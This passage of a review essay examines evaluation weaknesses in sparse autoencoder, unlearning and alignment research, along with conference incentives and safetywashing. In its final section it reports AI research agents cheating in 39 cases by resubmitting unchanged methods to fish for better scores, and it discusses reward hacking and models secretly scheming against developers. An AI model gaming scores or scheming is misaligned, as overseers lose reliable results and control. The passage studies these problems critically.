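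They acknowledge that one task is weak evidence against a general method. They changed course because the studies of steering and probing also gave evidence against it, and because nearly all the successes they knew of were in narrow or artificial settings.

### Do better scores mean more useful features?

Researchers who introduced new sparse autoencoders mostly reported how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity with a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could do this perfectly and still teach researchers nothing about the model, by giving every possible pattern of activity its own feature and activating one feature at a time.

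Researchers trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven kinds and scored them on eight measures. With fewer than 100 active features, BatchTopK reconstructed the model's activations most accurately, and Matryoshka came fifth. Yet in the usual range of sparsity, Matryoshka came first on five of the eight measures, including absorption. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected it. It was also the only kind that generally got better at separating concepts as the number of features grew. Part of its advantage disappeared in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, possibly because that model represents the tested concepts less clearly.

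Some of the new measures also turned out to be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six tests from the benchmark, which Chanin had helped create. Two of the tests switch features off. Spurious correlation removal checks whether this can remove a bias from a classifier, such as the use of gender to guess somebody's profession. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off the features for one category harms only the classifier for that category. When these tests switched off 500 features, scores fell as the autoencoders received more training. Chanin also made artificial data with known features and built a perfect autoencoder for it, which spurious correlation removal ranked below 11 of 35 ordinary autoencoders.

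Matryoshka had come first on both tests, so its lead now depends on the other three measures. Chanin found that the most reliable test was one based on the probing study's 113 datasets. But only seven of 34 scores clearly separated four Matryoshka autoencoders that differed in one setting, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, the winner changed with the random seed. Researchers may therefore be unable to detect a small improvement, and a new method that is no better than the old ones has a good chance of appearing to win.

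### Tests with random networks

Interpretability researchers had run into a related problem with saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that supposedly matter most to an image classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's learned weights with random ones. Some methods still produced almost the same maps, so their maps could not have explained what the classifier had learned.

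*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models. In automated scoring, one language model describes the texts that activate a feature, and another uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. Features from a model with random weights can score about as well as features from a trained one. A good score shows that a feature follows a recognizable pattern in the text, but not that the model learned that pattern.

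Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, put the randomness in the autoencoder instead. One variant had random decoder directions that training could not change, and another had a fixed random encoder. In a third, the decoder directions started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The third variant came close to ordinary autoencoders:

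| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts in the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The "near random" result is less damaging than its name suggests, because these features could still learn a good deal. A similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, and in a space with thousands of dimensions two random directions are almost at right angles. The variants with completely fixed parts did much worse at reconstruction (0.58 and 0.60) and at editing facts (about 0.6), but the one with fixed random directions could match a fully trained autoencoder on probing. Korznikov and colleagues think this is partly because some of 70,000 features will match almost any concept by chance.

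Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four versions of the sparse autoencoder each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. TopK found 43 per cent of the true features, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka found only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all common ones. This matters for safety because a feature for deception might well be rare. They present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

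### Discovery, later versions and successful uses

Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody has thought to label, which probes cannot do. Most of the negative studies tested the detection of known concepts, and defenders can fairly say that discovery is a different use. Smith and colleagues had an example of discovery in their own work. One feature that separated harmful from harmless requests well seemed to respond to question marks. The team then noticed that only the harmless examples included questions, and corrected the data. The correction also helped the linear probe that later beat the autoencoders. The team doubts that it would have noticed the problem without the autoencoder, except by reading through the examples.

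Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. In a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one autoencoder feature led them to notice that ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end with a full stop. But an ordinary probe, run over a large collection of other text, also responded most strongly to punctuation. Autoencoders may therefore be a convenient tool for discovery, but not the only one. A fair test would give two teams the same model or dataset with hidden faults, give only one of them an autoencoder, and count the faults each team finds.

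Defenders can also reasonably hope for better versions. Smith and colleagues find Matryoshka's progress on absorption encouraging, but admit that it is very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. However, the eight versions in the probing study had not yet produced a clear gain on a practical task.

Some applications succeeded. In one comparison where labelled examples were scarce, switching features off worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Other researchers used features to remove a bias from a classifier and to find undesirable behaviour in a model of human preferences. Kantamneni and colleagues note that each of these studies covers a single example and that the baselines varied in rigour.

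The dispute was still open in May 2026, when both Chanin's audit and the reply to AxBench appeared. Neither side defended the original hope that autoencoders would reveal a model's true concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen say autoencoders are not the cure-all people once expected, and critics such as Chanin want better benchmarks so that the work can continue. Google DeepMind also continued to work on autoencoders, releasing a second large collection, Gemma Scope 2, later in 2025.

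### A faster correction than in metaheuristics?

On the five questions for judging a research area, sparse autoencoders look different from both metaphor-named algorithms and preference training. Names multiplied quickly, and several versions are identical to others under certain settings. BatchTopK with a batch of one token is TopK, JumpReLU with all thresholds set to 0 is the original ReLU version, and a Matryoshka autoencoder with a single set of features is an ordinary one. But each name refers to a specific fix, and researchers openly acknowledge older work. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, trace sparse autoencoders to Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes.

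The evidence on baselines and artefacts is less favourable. Newer autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately, but their lead over simple methods in steering and probing mostly disappeared in fair tests. The high scores of partly random autoencoders are an artefact comparable to centre bias, because the test rewards something other than what it should measure. Users outside interpretability research have had little reason to switch, since prompts and linear probes take less compute and usually work better. The main fault was therefore that researchers spent a year improving a score before checking whether it predicted anything useful, not that they kept renaming one method.

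Sparse autoencoder researchers checked their methods sooner than optimization researchers had. Nine years passed between harmony search and Weyland's analysis, and five between the grey wolf optimizer and the first description of its bias. The first sparse autoencoders for language models appeared in autumn 2023, and the AxBench, probing and DeepMind results all followed within about a year and a half. Much of the criticism came from people with a stake in the method. Rajamanoharan and Conmy, who led the work on the Gated version, helped write the DeepMind report. Neel Nanda was a co-author of the Gated, BatchTopK and Matryoshka papers as well as SAEBench, the probing study and the DeepMind report. Simon's analysis of biogeography-based optimization, which he had introduced himself, is a rare equivalent in research on metaphor-named algorithms.

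This overlap makes the negative results more credible, but they are less independent than their number suggests. AxBench and the tests with random networks did come from other groups. Machine learning research also moves faster than optimization research, so a year and a half was enough time for ten new versions. In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier negative results on practical tasks, so either few people had run such tests or few had published the results.

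The criticism's effect on what researchers do is less clear. Nobody seems to have counted new kinds of autoencoder before and after 2025. DeepMind's team moved on to other projects, but Korznikov and colleagues published a new kind of autoencoder, OrtSAE, in 2025, only months before their sanity checks.

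## Unlearning methods, 2023 to 2026

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer holds or uses particular information. By contrast, preference training can teach a language model to refuse a dangerous request, but the model keeps the knowledge it would need to answer.

### Two aims and a costly standard

One aim of unlearning is to remove private or copyrighted text. European law lets people ask a company to delete their data, and authors have sued AI companies over the use of their books. According to *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the owner of a text might want the model to stop repeating it word for word, stop answering questions about it and show no sign of having trained on it.

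The other aim is to remove hazardous knowledge, such as how to develop a biological weapon. Nobody has a complete list of the texts to remove, and much of the knowledge also has legitimate uses. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, would call this aim "censorship" or "alignment" and keep "unlearning" for removing the influence of specific training data.

The obvious way to make a model forget specific texts is to retrain it from scratch without them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this the best approach in principle, but it costs far too much to repeat for every request. Researchers therefore use retraining mainly as a standard for judging cheaper methods. A retrained model would still guess when asked about a book that wasn't in its training data, and would sometimes be right. A model that gets every such question wrong has forgotten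 too much, and its errors could reveal that somebody removed the book.

### Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO

Ordinary training raises the probability p that the model gives to a text. Gradient ascent lowers p for the texts to be forgotten by minimizing log p, which has no lower limit. Halving p lowers log p by 0.69 whether p starts at one half or at one in a million, so training keeps changing the model long after it has stopped producing the text. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general performance soon dropped to zero and its output became gibberish. A common remedy, GradDiff, also trains the model on texts it should keep.

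Negative preference optimization (NPO) is the DPO loss without the preferred answer. If q is the text's probability under the original model, NPO minimizes

(2/β) log(1 + (p/q)^β)

which can't fall below 0. Its update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by

w = 2p^β / (p^β + q^β)

At the start p equals q, so w is 1 and the two methods make the same update. Once p has fallen to a hundredth of q, w is 0.02 for β = 1, and training on that text almost stops. For β = 0.1, w is still 0.77. Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO turns into the older method, gradient ascent, as β approaches 0.

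SimNPO drops the original model from the formula, as SimPO did with DPO. With s again as the typical probability of one token, it minimizes

−(2/β) log σ(−β log s − γ)

Here γ is normally 0. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that NPO applies too much optimization to texts that are easy to forget. In their test, NPO scored 0.81 for forgetting the longer half of the answers but only 0.58 for the shorter half. Three of NPO's four inventors co-wrote the paper.

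### RMU and its variants

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal activity instead of targeting the probability of its answers. If h is the activity in one layer and h₀ is what it was before unlearning, RMU minimizes

‖h − cu‖² on texts to forget, plus ‖h − h₀‖² on texts to keep

where u is a random direction and c sets how far to push. The method began with a more meaningful direction. An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) subtracted the model's activity after "You are an expert at" a topic from its activity after "You are a novice at" it.

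On a model with 7 billion weights, accuracy on hazardous biology questions was 29.3 per cent after unlearning with the novice version and 31.2 per cent with the random version. Guessing would give 25 per cent. General knowledge scores were almost identical, at 57.0 and 57.1. The question sets differed slightly, but imitating a novice seems to have contributed little.

Several later methods mainly change the target. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives formulas for the first three methods in this table. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) introduces SRMU, and *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes ReVa.

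| Method | Target for the activity on texts to forget |
|---|---|
| RMU | A random direction with a fixed length |
| Adaptive RMU | A random direction whose length depends on the original activity |
| RSV | The original activity plus a random vector |
| SRMU | A random pattern of +1s and −1s, applied to selected features |
| ReVa | A direction associated with refusing to answer |

### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP measure

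*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 fictional authors generated by GPT-4, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all of them and then try to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of them. The facts exist nowhere else, so a model trained only on the remaining authors can serve as a reference, and training it takes little compute. "Forget quality" is the p-value of a test for differences between the two models in the relative probability they assign to right and wrong answers. A p-value above 0.05 usually counts as success, although it shows only that the test found no clear difference. "Model utility" combines nine measures of the knowledge that remains in the model.

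The combined utility score can hide a lot of damage. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99 and a utility of 0.58, compared with a utility of 0.62 for the reference model. But on questions about authors it was supposed to retain knowledge of, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones was only 0.54, compared with 0.97 for the reference.

MUSE uses real news articles and the Harry Potter books, and adds tests for privacy, large removals and successive removals. Only one of the eight methods Lee and colleagues tried avoided severe privacy leakage. Fan and colleagues later ran SimNPO on the news articles. On questions about the removed articles, the original model scored 63, NPO 57, SimNPO 45 and a retrained model 33.

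WMDP consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote questions about knowledge close to the dangerous details, so that the benchmark would not itself reveal those details. An unlearning method should reduce accuracy on WMDP to the level of guessing without lowering scores on MMLU, a general test. RMU's effect was imprecise, as it also lowered accuracy on MMLU's virology questions from 52 per cent to 26.

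### Small changes to the questions

Thaker and colleagues argue that such benchmarks are weak measures of progress. They surveyed 72 papers from 2024 and found that 82 per cent used one set of questions about what to forget and another about what to keep. A method can then score well just by detecting which set a question comes from.

Researchers put two TOFU questions into one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. In one example, a retrained model invented an answer to the first and got the second right. A model trained to say "I don't know" refused to answer either. ECO, which uses a classifier to spot questions about forgotten authors, answered both correctly in this example but more often refused both. Gradient ascent had looked weaker when the questions were asked separately, but its scores hardly changed when they were combined.

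In one test for WMDP, a wrong answer in each of a set of harmless MMLU questions was replaced with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the texts to forget. The original model generally scored slightly higher on the changed questions, but after RMU, accuracy fell by about 28 points, almost to chance.

Very simple baselines also did well. One program blocked any exchange that contained the full name of a forgotten TOFU author. It blocked at least 99.7 per cent of the questions about those authors and no others. On WMDP, a simple classifier trained on half the test questions reduced biology accuracy on the other half to 31.7 per cent, close to RMU's result, and lowered virology accuracy far less than RMU did. It was much less effective on cybersecurity.

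These filters remove nothing from the model, so they can help only a company that controls how people use it. The classifier also needed examples of the test questions. Worse, the first version of ECO relied on the word "college" in a line that the testing software added to harmless questions. Without that line, its classifier was right 37 per cent of the time, which is below chance.

### OpenUnlearning and the order of the methods

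In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) put nine methods, 16 measures and all three benchmarks into one software framework. To test 12 of the measures, they trained 30 models on certain TOFU facts and 30 without them, then checked how well each measure distinguished the two groups. The truth ratio, which underlies forget quality, did best, scoring 0.95 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

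A good measure should also give stable results, because knowledge that seemed to have been removed has often proved recoverable. Dorna and colleagues therefore altered models that had passed a measure and checked whether they still passed. The best measure overall was extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. Privacy measures distinguished the groups well, but their results were less stable.

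They then compared eight methods on TOFU, using a model with 1 billion weights and trying 27 combinations of settings for each method. The total score was the harmonic mean of scores for forgetting, usefulness and privacy, where privacy meant similarity to a retrained model. They also calculated a total without the privacy score. AltPO, in the third row, trains the model to give plausible false answers.

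| Method | With privacy | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| AltPO | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| GradDiff | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Leaving privacy out of the score moved GradDiff from last place to first and SimNPO from first to sixth, although the models were the same. The retrained model, which is the ideal result, got 0.31 for forgetting, because it could still guess, and 0.99 for usefulness. The harmonic mean of these two is about 0.47 (the published table repeats 0.58, the model's score with privacy). Six of the eight methods would therefore beat the ideal result, so the score without privacy rewards forgetting too much.

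Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and usefulness alone, because measuring privacy requires a retrained model for comparison, which developers normally don't have. NPO might have placed higher in the ranking that includes privacy with settings that made it forget less.

### Comparisons in 2026

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) covered 12 algorithms on four models, the largest with 32 billion weights. It also tried eight variants of a technique called RNA, which did not materially change the main trends. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested six methods on the same starting model and data, and included methods that change only the prompt.

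Researchers still don't usually test unlearning methods under common conditions. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that inconsistent evaluations make direct comparison difficult. The same method name can also refer to different procedures. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes SimNPO as having no explicit loss term for text the model should retain, but Fan and colleagues combined it with one.

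Papers that introduce new methods vary in how carefully they compare against baselines. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) tuned every method and counted only models that kept at least 95 per cent of their usefulness, but all the competing methods came from one family. In November, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reported that its method beat RMU on WMDP. It used two small models from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

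### Leaving the data out

A developer can also remove hazardous texts before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered data. The models lacked much of the targeted knowledge about biological threats, and the researchers detected no loss of unrelated abilities. The models were also more than ten times as resistant to attempts to restore that knowledge as models with safeguards added after training.

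However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information that appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. Filtering also requires someone to decide which biology is hazardous, and it can't help once a model has been trained, such as when a person later asks a company to delete data. Li and colleagues had pointed out in 2024 that most users have no say in what goes into the training data.

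### Redundant methods and an unsolved problem

On the five questions for judging a research area, unlearning shows several signs of redundant invention. The number of named methods has grown. *RA²* (2026) lists eight that work on a model's internal activity and then adds its own. Many methods also reduce to a common form, though their inventors usually acknowledge this.

Whether gains survive tuning depends on how the methods are scored. SimNPO clearly beat NPO when the score included privacy, but lost to it otherwise. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removes targeted data more strongly than NPO, though it also damages the model. The evidence of artefacts is the strongest of the five, because changing one wrong answer was enough to ruin RMU's results on harmless questions. On adoption, Lee and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the methods were not ready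 for practical use. OpenUnlearning's models soon had more than 20,000 downloads, but that shows interest in research rather than use in products.

The variants of RNA and the versions of RMU that change only the target look redundant unless independent tests show a benefit. The large number of methods is easier to excuse here than in metaheuristics, where inventors of animal-named algorithms often ignored strong existing methods. Unlearning researchers have no method that uses little compute and matches retraining in forgetting, usefulness and privacy, so they have good reason to keep trying. For hazardous knowledge, they also have no retrained model to aim for. A doctor and an attacker may need some of the same facts about a virus, and researchers can't determine which of those facts a model should keep by improving the loss function.

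## Incentives in alignment research and the remedies that could carry over

Alignment researchers need publications as much as the inventors of animal-named algorithms do, and they can often get a paper from a small change to a loss function. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two fields, so the parallels here combine separate evidence from each.

### More papers, less experienced reviewers

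Much alignment research goes to the three largest machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Submissions to the main track of NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICML received 12,107 submissions in 2025, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML statistics*, and 24,661 in 2026, according to ICML (2026). These totals cover all of machine learning, so they don't show how fast alignment research is growing.

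Finding experienced reviewers seems harder than keeping the reviewing load manageable. ICLR (2026) received 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people, or about four each, but ICLR later calculated that about 20 per cent of the 2026 submissions had no author who qualified as a reviewer. An inexperienced reviewer may not notice that a new loss is an old one with a different setting, or that the baseline had a bad learning rate.

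ICML's organizers warn that noisy review scores also encourage researchers to submit more borderline papers and hope for luck. If each such paper has a 25 per cent chance of acceptance, and the decisions are independent, someone who submits four has a 68 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. Researchers can therefore improve their chances of getting a paper accepted by splitting a project into four small variants.

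Language models have made papers easier to write. In 2026 the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required people to write the text themselves. NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 of these papers (18.4 per cent) for breaking the rule and asked for evidence on another 123. A detection program had flagged every passage as machine-written in 28 per cent of the papers, up from 8 per cent a year earlier. Arguments are probably easier to generate than experiments, but in the track for evaluations and datasets, the share of papers with at least 90 per cent of their passages flagged also rose, from 0.8 to 9.3 per cent. A machine-written paper can still report a good experiment, so these figures don't measure the quality of the research.

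### "Safetywashing"

A method can also look better than it is because the test measures something other than safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how closely safety tests track general capability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. The score was a weighted sum, with weights chosen to capture as much as possible of the differences between models, about 71 per cent. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

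1 − 6(d₁² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Two capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. A safety test with a similar correlation is therefore hard to tell apart from another capability test. These are some of the results, with higher safety scores always meaning a safer model:

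| Test | Property | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people wrote | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
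| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half the safety tests they studied tracked capability closely. A developer can raise the score on such a test by training a larger model and then report the rise as progress in safety, which they call safetywashing. The larger model may also know more about biological weapons. The metric-learning paper that paired its new loss with a newer network had the same problem, because the gain could have come from the network.

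Calibration is a clear example of how a test can mix two things. A well-calibrated model that is 90 per cent sure of its answers is right 90 per cent of the time. A common measure, the Brier score, can be split into two parts. For answers given with confidence c, of which a share p are correct, it is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

and lower is better. Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is 90 per cent sure and right 90 per cent of the time gets 0 + 0.09. One that is 60 per cent sure and right 60 per cent of the time gets 0 + 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate one looks much better. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and a measure based only on the first part had 0.20.

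Ren and colleagues use a term from psychology, the jangle fallacy, for the belief that two things must differ because they have different names. Harmony search benefited from the same mistake. They suggest three reasons the mistake occurs in safety research: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants. These reasons are plausible, but Ren and colleagues didn't measure how common any of them is.

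A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with capability. Truthful answers matter even if more capable models give more of them, and such a test can still show which of two training methods works better on the same model. A strong negative correlation doesn't show that a test is good, since a model that knows nothing gets an excellent safety score on WMDP. Unlearning researchers therefore also test general knowledge.

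The models in the study, such as Llama-3 70B, are now several generations old, so the individual correlations need recalculating. Some later work avoids part of the problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared each trained model with its own untrained version and rejected methods that clearly lowered the model's score on any of three capability tests. The comparison prevents a stronger starting model from being mistaken for a better method, and the capability tests make it harder for a method to improve safety scores by making the model less capable. But the safety tests may still partly measure capability.

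### How alignment differs from optimization

Alignment research has some advantages over metaheuristics research. Companies that train large models use the methods themselves, so they lose money if a method doesn't work. Researchers also criticise methods sooner, as they did with sparse autoencoders. NeurIPS (2026) introduced a category for negative results in its main track, and its reviewing guidelines state that original work doesn't have to introduce a new method. However, a negative result has to be surprising to qualify, and few people would now be surprised to learn that another variant of DPO is no better than DPO.

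Other differences make alignment harder to study. Researchers can compute an optimizer's error on the Sphere function exactly, but they have to measure honesty with indirect tests, often with a language model as the judge. Outsiders can't repeat many of the most relevant experiments, because companies keep their best models and training data private.

What an alignment test measures can also change as new models are developed. The Sphere function, by contrast, is the same optimization problem it was in the 1990s. ANLI is a collection of language questions that researchers chose because they fooled the models of the time. Ren and colleagues think it may have measured something separate from capability in earlier models, but by 2024 its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with capability. Alignment researchers will therefore have to repeat their checks more often than optimization researchers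 do.

### Standard terminology

When Weyland described harmony search without its musical terms, it was easy to recognize as an evolution strategy. Tang and colleagues did something similar for preference training when they wrote DPO, IPO and SLiC as three functions of one margin. Restating a method in standard mathematics takes about a page per paper and is the least work of the remedies. It would change less in alignment than in metaheuristics, because most alignment papers already use standard mathematics.

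The terms for a method's goal need more attention. "Alignment" can mean that users like a model's answers or that the model doesn't deceive them, and the MT-Bench result suggests that tests of whether users like the answers mostly measure capability. Chen and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by defining each problem as a specific behaviour. They define deception, for example, as a model under pressure stating something it privately knows to be false.

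Shared terms can still mislead, because two tests of "sycophancy" may measure different things. Chen and colleagues found that when they trained a model to do well on only one test of a problem, the improvement didn't generalize.

### Tuned simple baselines

Of the remedies, comparing new methods with equally tuned baselines has the strongest evidence. Ten of the 11 new metaheuristics in Ma and colleagues' experiment lost to established methods when both were tuned equally. In alignment, equal tuning removed most of the differences between pairwise variants of DPO, and in AxBench a plain prompt beat every steering method.

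Tuning baselines is also expensive. The experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues would have taken 651 days on a single GPU, and few university groups can afford that for each paper. A shared platform such as OpenUnlearning can spread the cost if somebody tunes each baseline once and publishes the settings, though new models will need new tuning.

The main danger in comparing a method with a baseline is that the two may serve different purposes. For example, neither a prompt nor a filter can protect a model once an attacker has a copy, so a method that scores lower than either on a benchmark may still be the only one that works for its purpose. Researchers should therefore state who could use the baseline instead, and under what conditions.

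### Tests without the suspected artefact

Kůdela moved the solution and found that 47 of 90 optimizers had depended on its original position. Alignment researchers have used equally simple changes, such as inserting "SARS-CoV-2" as a wrong answer in harmless questions or giving an autoencoder random directions. These experiments usually take little work, but somebody has to suspect the right artefact first. Researchers took five years to do that for the grey wolf optimizer, even though its formula was public and only a few lines long, and a language model has no such formula to inspect.

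The correlation with capability is useful here because the designers of any new benchmark can calculate it from existing models' scores, even if they don't suspect a specific problem. Ren and colleagues recommend that designers always report it.

Removing one artefact from a test can leave others in place. Shifting the test functions, for instance, didn't remove the advantage of programs that adjust one variable at a time. Developers can also train their models on a new test once it is public. And a correction can hide real improvements. If a medical chatbot gives fewer false answers because it has learned more medicine, a test that adjusts for knowledge won't measure that benefit to patients.

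### Ablations

In the analysis of L-SHADE-EpSin, only one of the algorithm's additions made a significant difference. For language models, Liu and colleagues got better results with two well-chosen techniques than with the longer list in DAPO. In both cases, ablation turned a complicated method into a simpler one that others could build on.

For a method with five new parts, removing one at a time takes five extra training runs. Testing every combination takes 32 runs, and repeating each with five random seeds brings the total to 160. Researchers can save money by using small models, but Liu and colleagues also found that a part can help one model and harm another.

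Removing one part at a time can give the wrong answer even on the right model. If two parts prevent the same problem, removing either one alone changes nothing, and the researcher may conclude that neither is needed. Removing both would show that at least one of them is.

### Rules for journals and conferences

The evidence is weakest for editorial rules, since nobody knows whether restricting metaphors reduced the number of redundant algorithms. Machine-learning conferences are now trying their own rules. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes a rule meant to discourage "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme. Anyone who submits several related papers has to cite and discuss each of them in the others. ICLR 2027 limits everyone to 20 submissions and allows only one paper without a qualified reviewer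 among its authors.

These rules affect people who submit many papers, but not twenty teams that each publish one variant of DPO. Most of the algorithms in the Bestiary likewise came from people other than its six most prolific inventors. The limit of 20 will barely reduce the total number of submissions, because fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors exceeded it the year before. ICLR's organizers also admit that the rules may hurt established researchers from other fields and tempt qualified reviewers to be listed as authors on papers they didn't work on.

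Enforcement is difficult too. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers had broken its rules on language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment in which the conference randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to either a ban on language models or a policy that allowed limited help. The choice of policy made almost no difference to decisions. But 22.5 per cent of the surveyed reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, so the experiment measured the effect of the rule, not of the models. Conferences could also use random assignment to test a rule about baselines or ablations, which would give them better evidence than the journals have about their rules on metaphors.

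Strict rules could also block unusual ideas at an early stage. One condition in the 2021 open letter is a fair comparison with the best current methods. The 1995 paper on particle swarms would have failed it because its tests were too modest.

NeurIPS now has a category called "Concept & Feasibility" for highly original ideas that are too broad to validate in one paper. One of its two examples is a 2017 paper on capsule networks, a new kind of neural network that the inventors tested mainly on pictures of handwritten digits. Inventors could use such a category to avoid comparisons they expect to lose, so reviewers have to apply a higher standard of originality. Alignment conferences and journals could go further and require different evidence for different claims. In an early paper, researchers who claim only to have found a new mechanism would need an experiment showing that it works. Researchers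 who claim to beat existing methods would need to compare theirs with tuned baselines.

### AI systems that do the research

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do alignment research themselves. For each of ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a small language model. An agent picks an idea, describes it in a short paper with fixed headings, trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and receives a score. Another AI system checks beforehand that the code matches the description. All five agents can see every result and continue for up to 48 hours.

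The agents produced 1,601 methods. The highest-scoring method for each problem also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen, and gains carried over to larger models. But most of the methods were variations on a few themes. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98 per cent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95 per cent of those for power-seeking used preference training, mostly DPO. The methods also became more complicated over time, although the more complicated ones had little or no advantage over others from the same stage of a run. Sörensen's complaint about "Frankenstein methods" would apply to many of them.

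This repetition did less harm than it would in a journal. The agents shared their results, so it made sense for them to concentrate on what worked, and nobody had to read 1,601 papers that each introduced a new name. When Chen and colleagues required more novelty, the winning method did much better in later audits for power-seeking and worse in those for sycophancy.

The agents' best methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison wasn't equal. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 5 points above their true value on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct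 comparison.

Agents were also caught cheating in 39 cases. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance, much like the optimization researchers who "tuned" their random seeds.

The same setup could make replication cheap. Retesting 100 published methods on a small model, with five seeds each and half an hour per run, would take 250 GPU-hours, or about ten days on one GPU. An agent costs roughly 4 dollars an hour, whereas Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers 150 dollars. The fixed format and the code check would also prevent missing details and descriptions that don't match the program, two common obstacles to replication.

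Agents may be worse at finding flaws in a test. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that current agents are not good enough at finding reward hacks, where a system earns a high score without doing the intended task. It also reports that people still play a pivotal part in creating benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues saw no benefit from giving agents a human idea to start with, but their agents only had to improve scores on tests that people had already chosen and checked, so both findings can be right.

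Mistakes in those tests will matter more as developers delegate more of the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. The research ends with an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). A redundant optimizer mostly wastes an engineer's time, but a biased test in this process could lead a developer to trust a dangerous model with the research on its successor.
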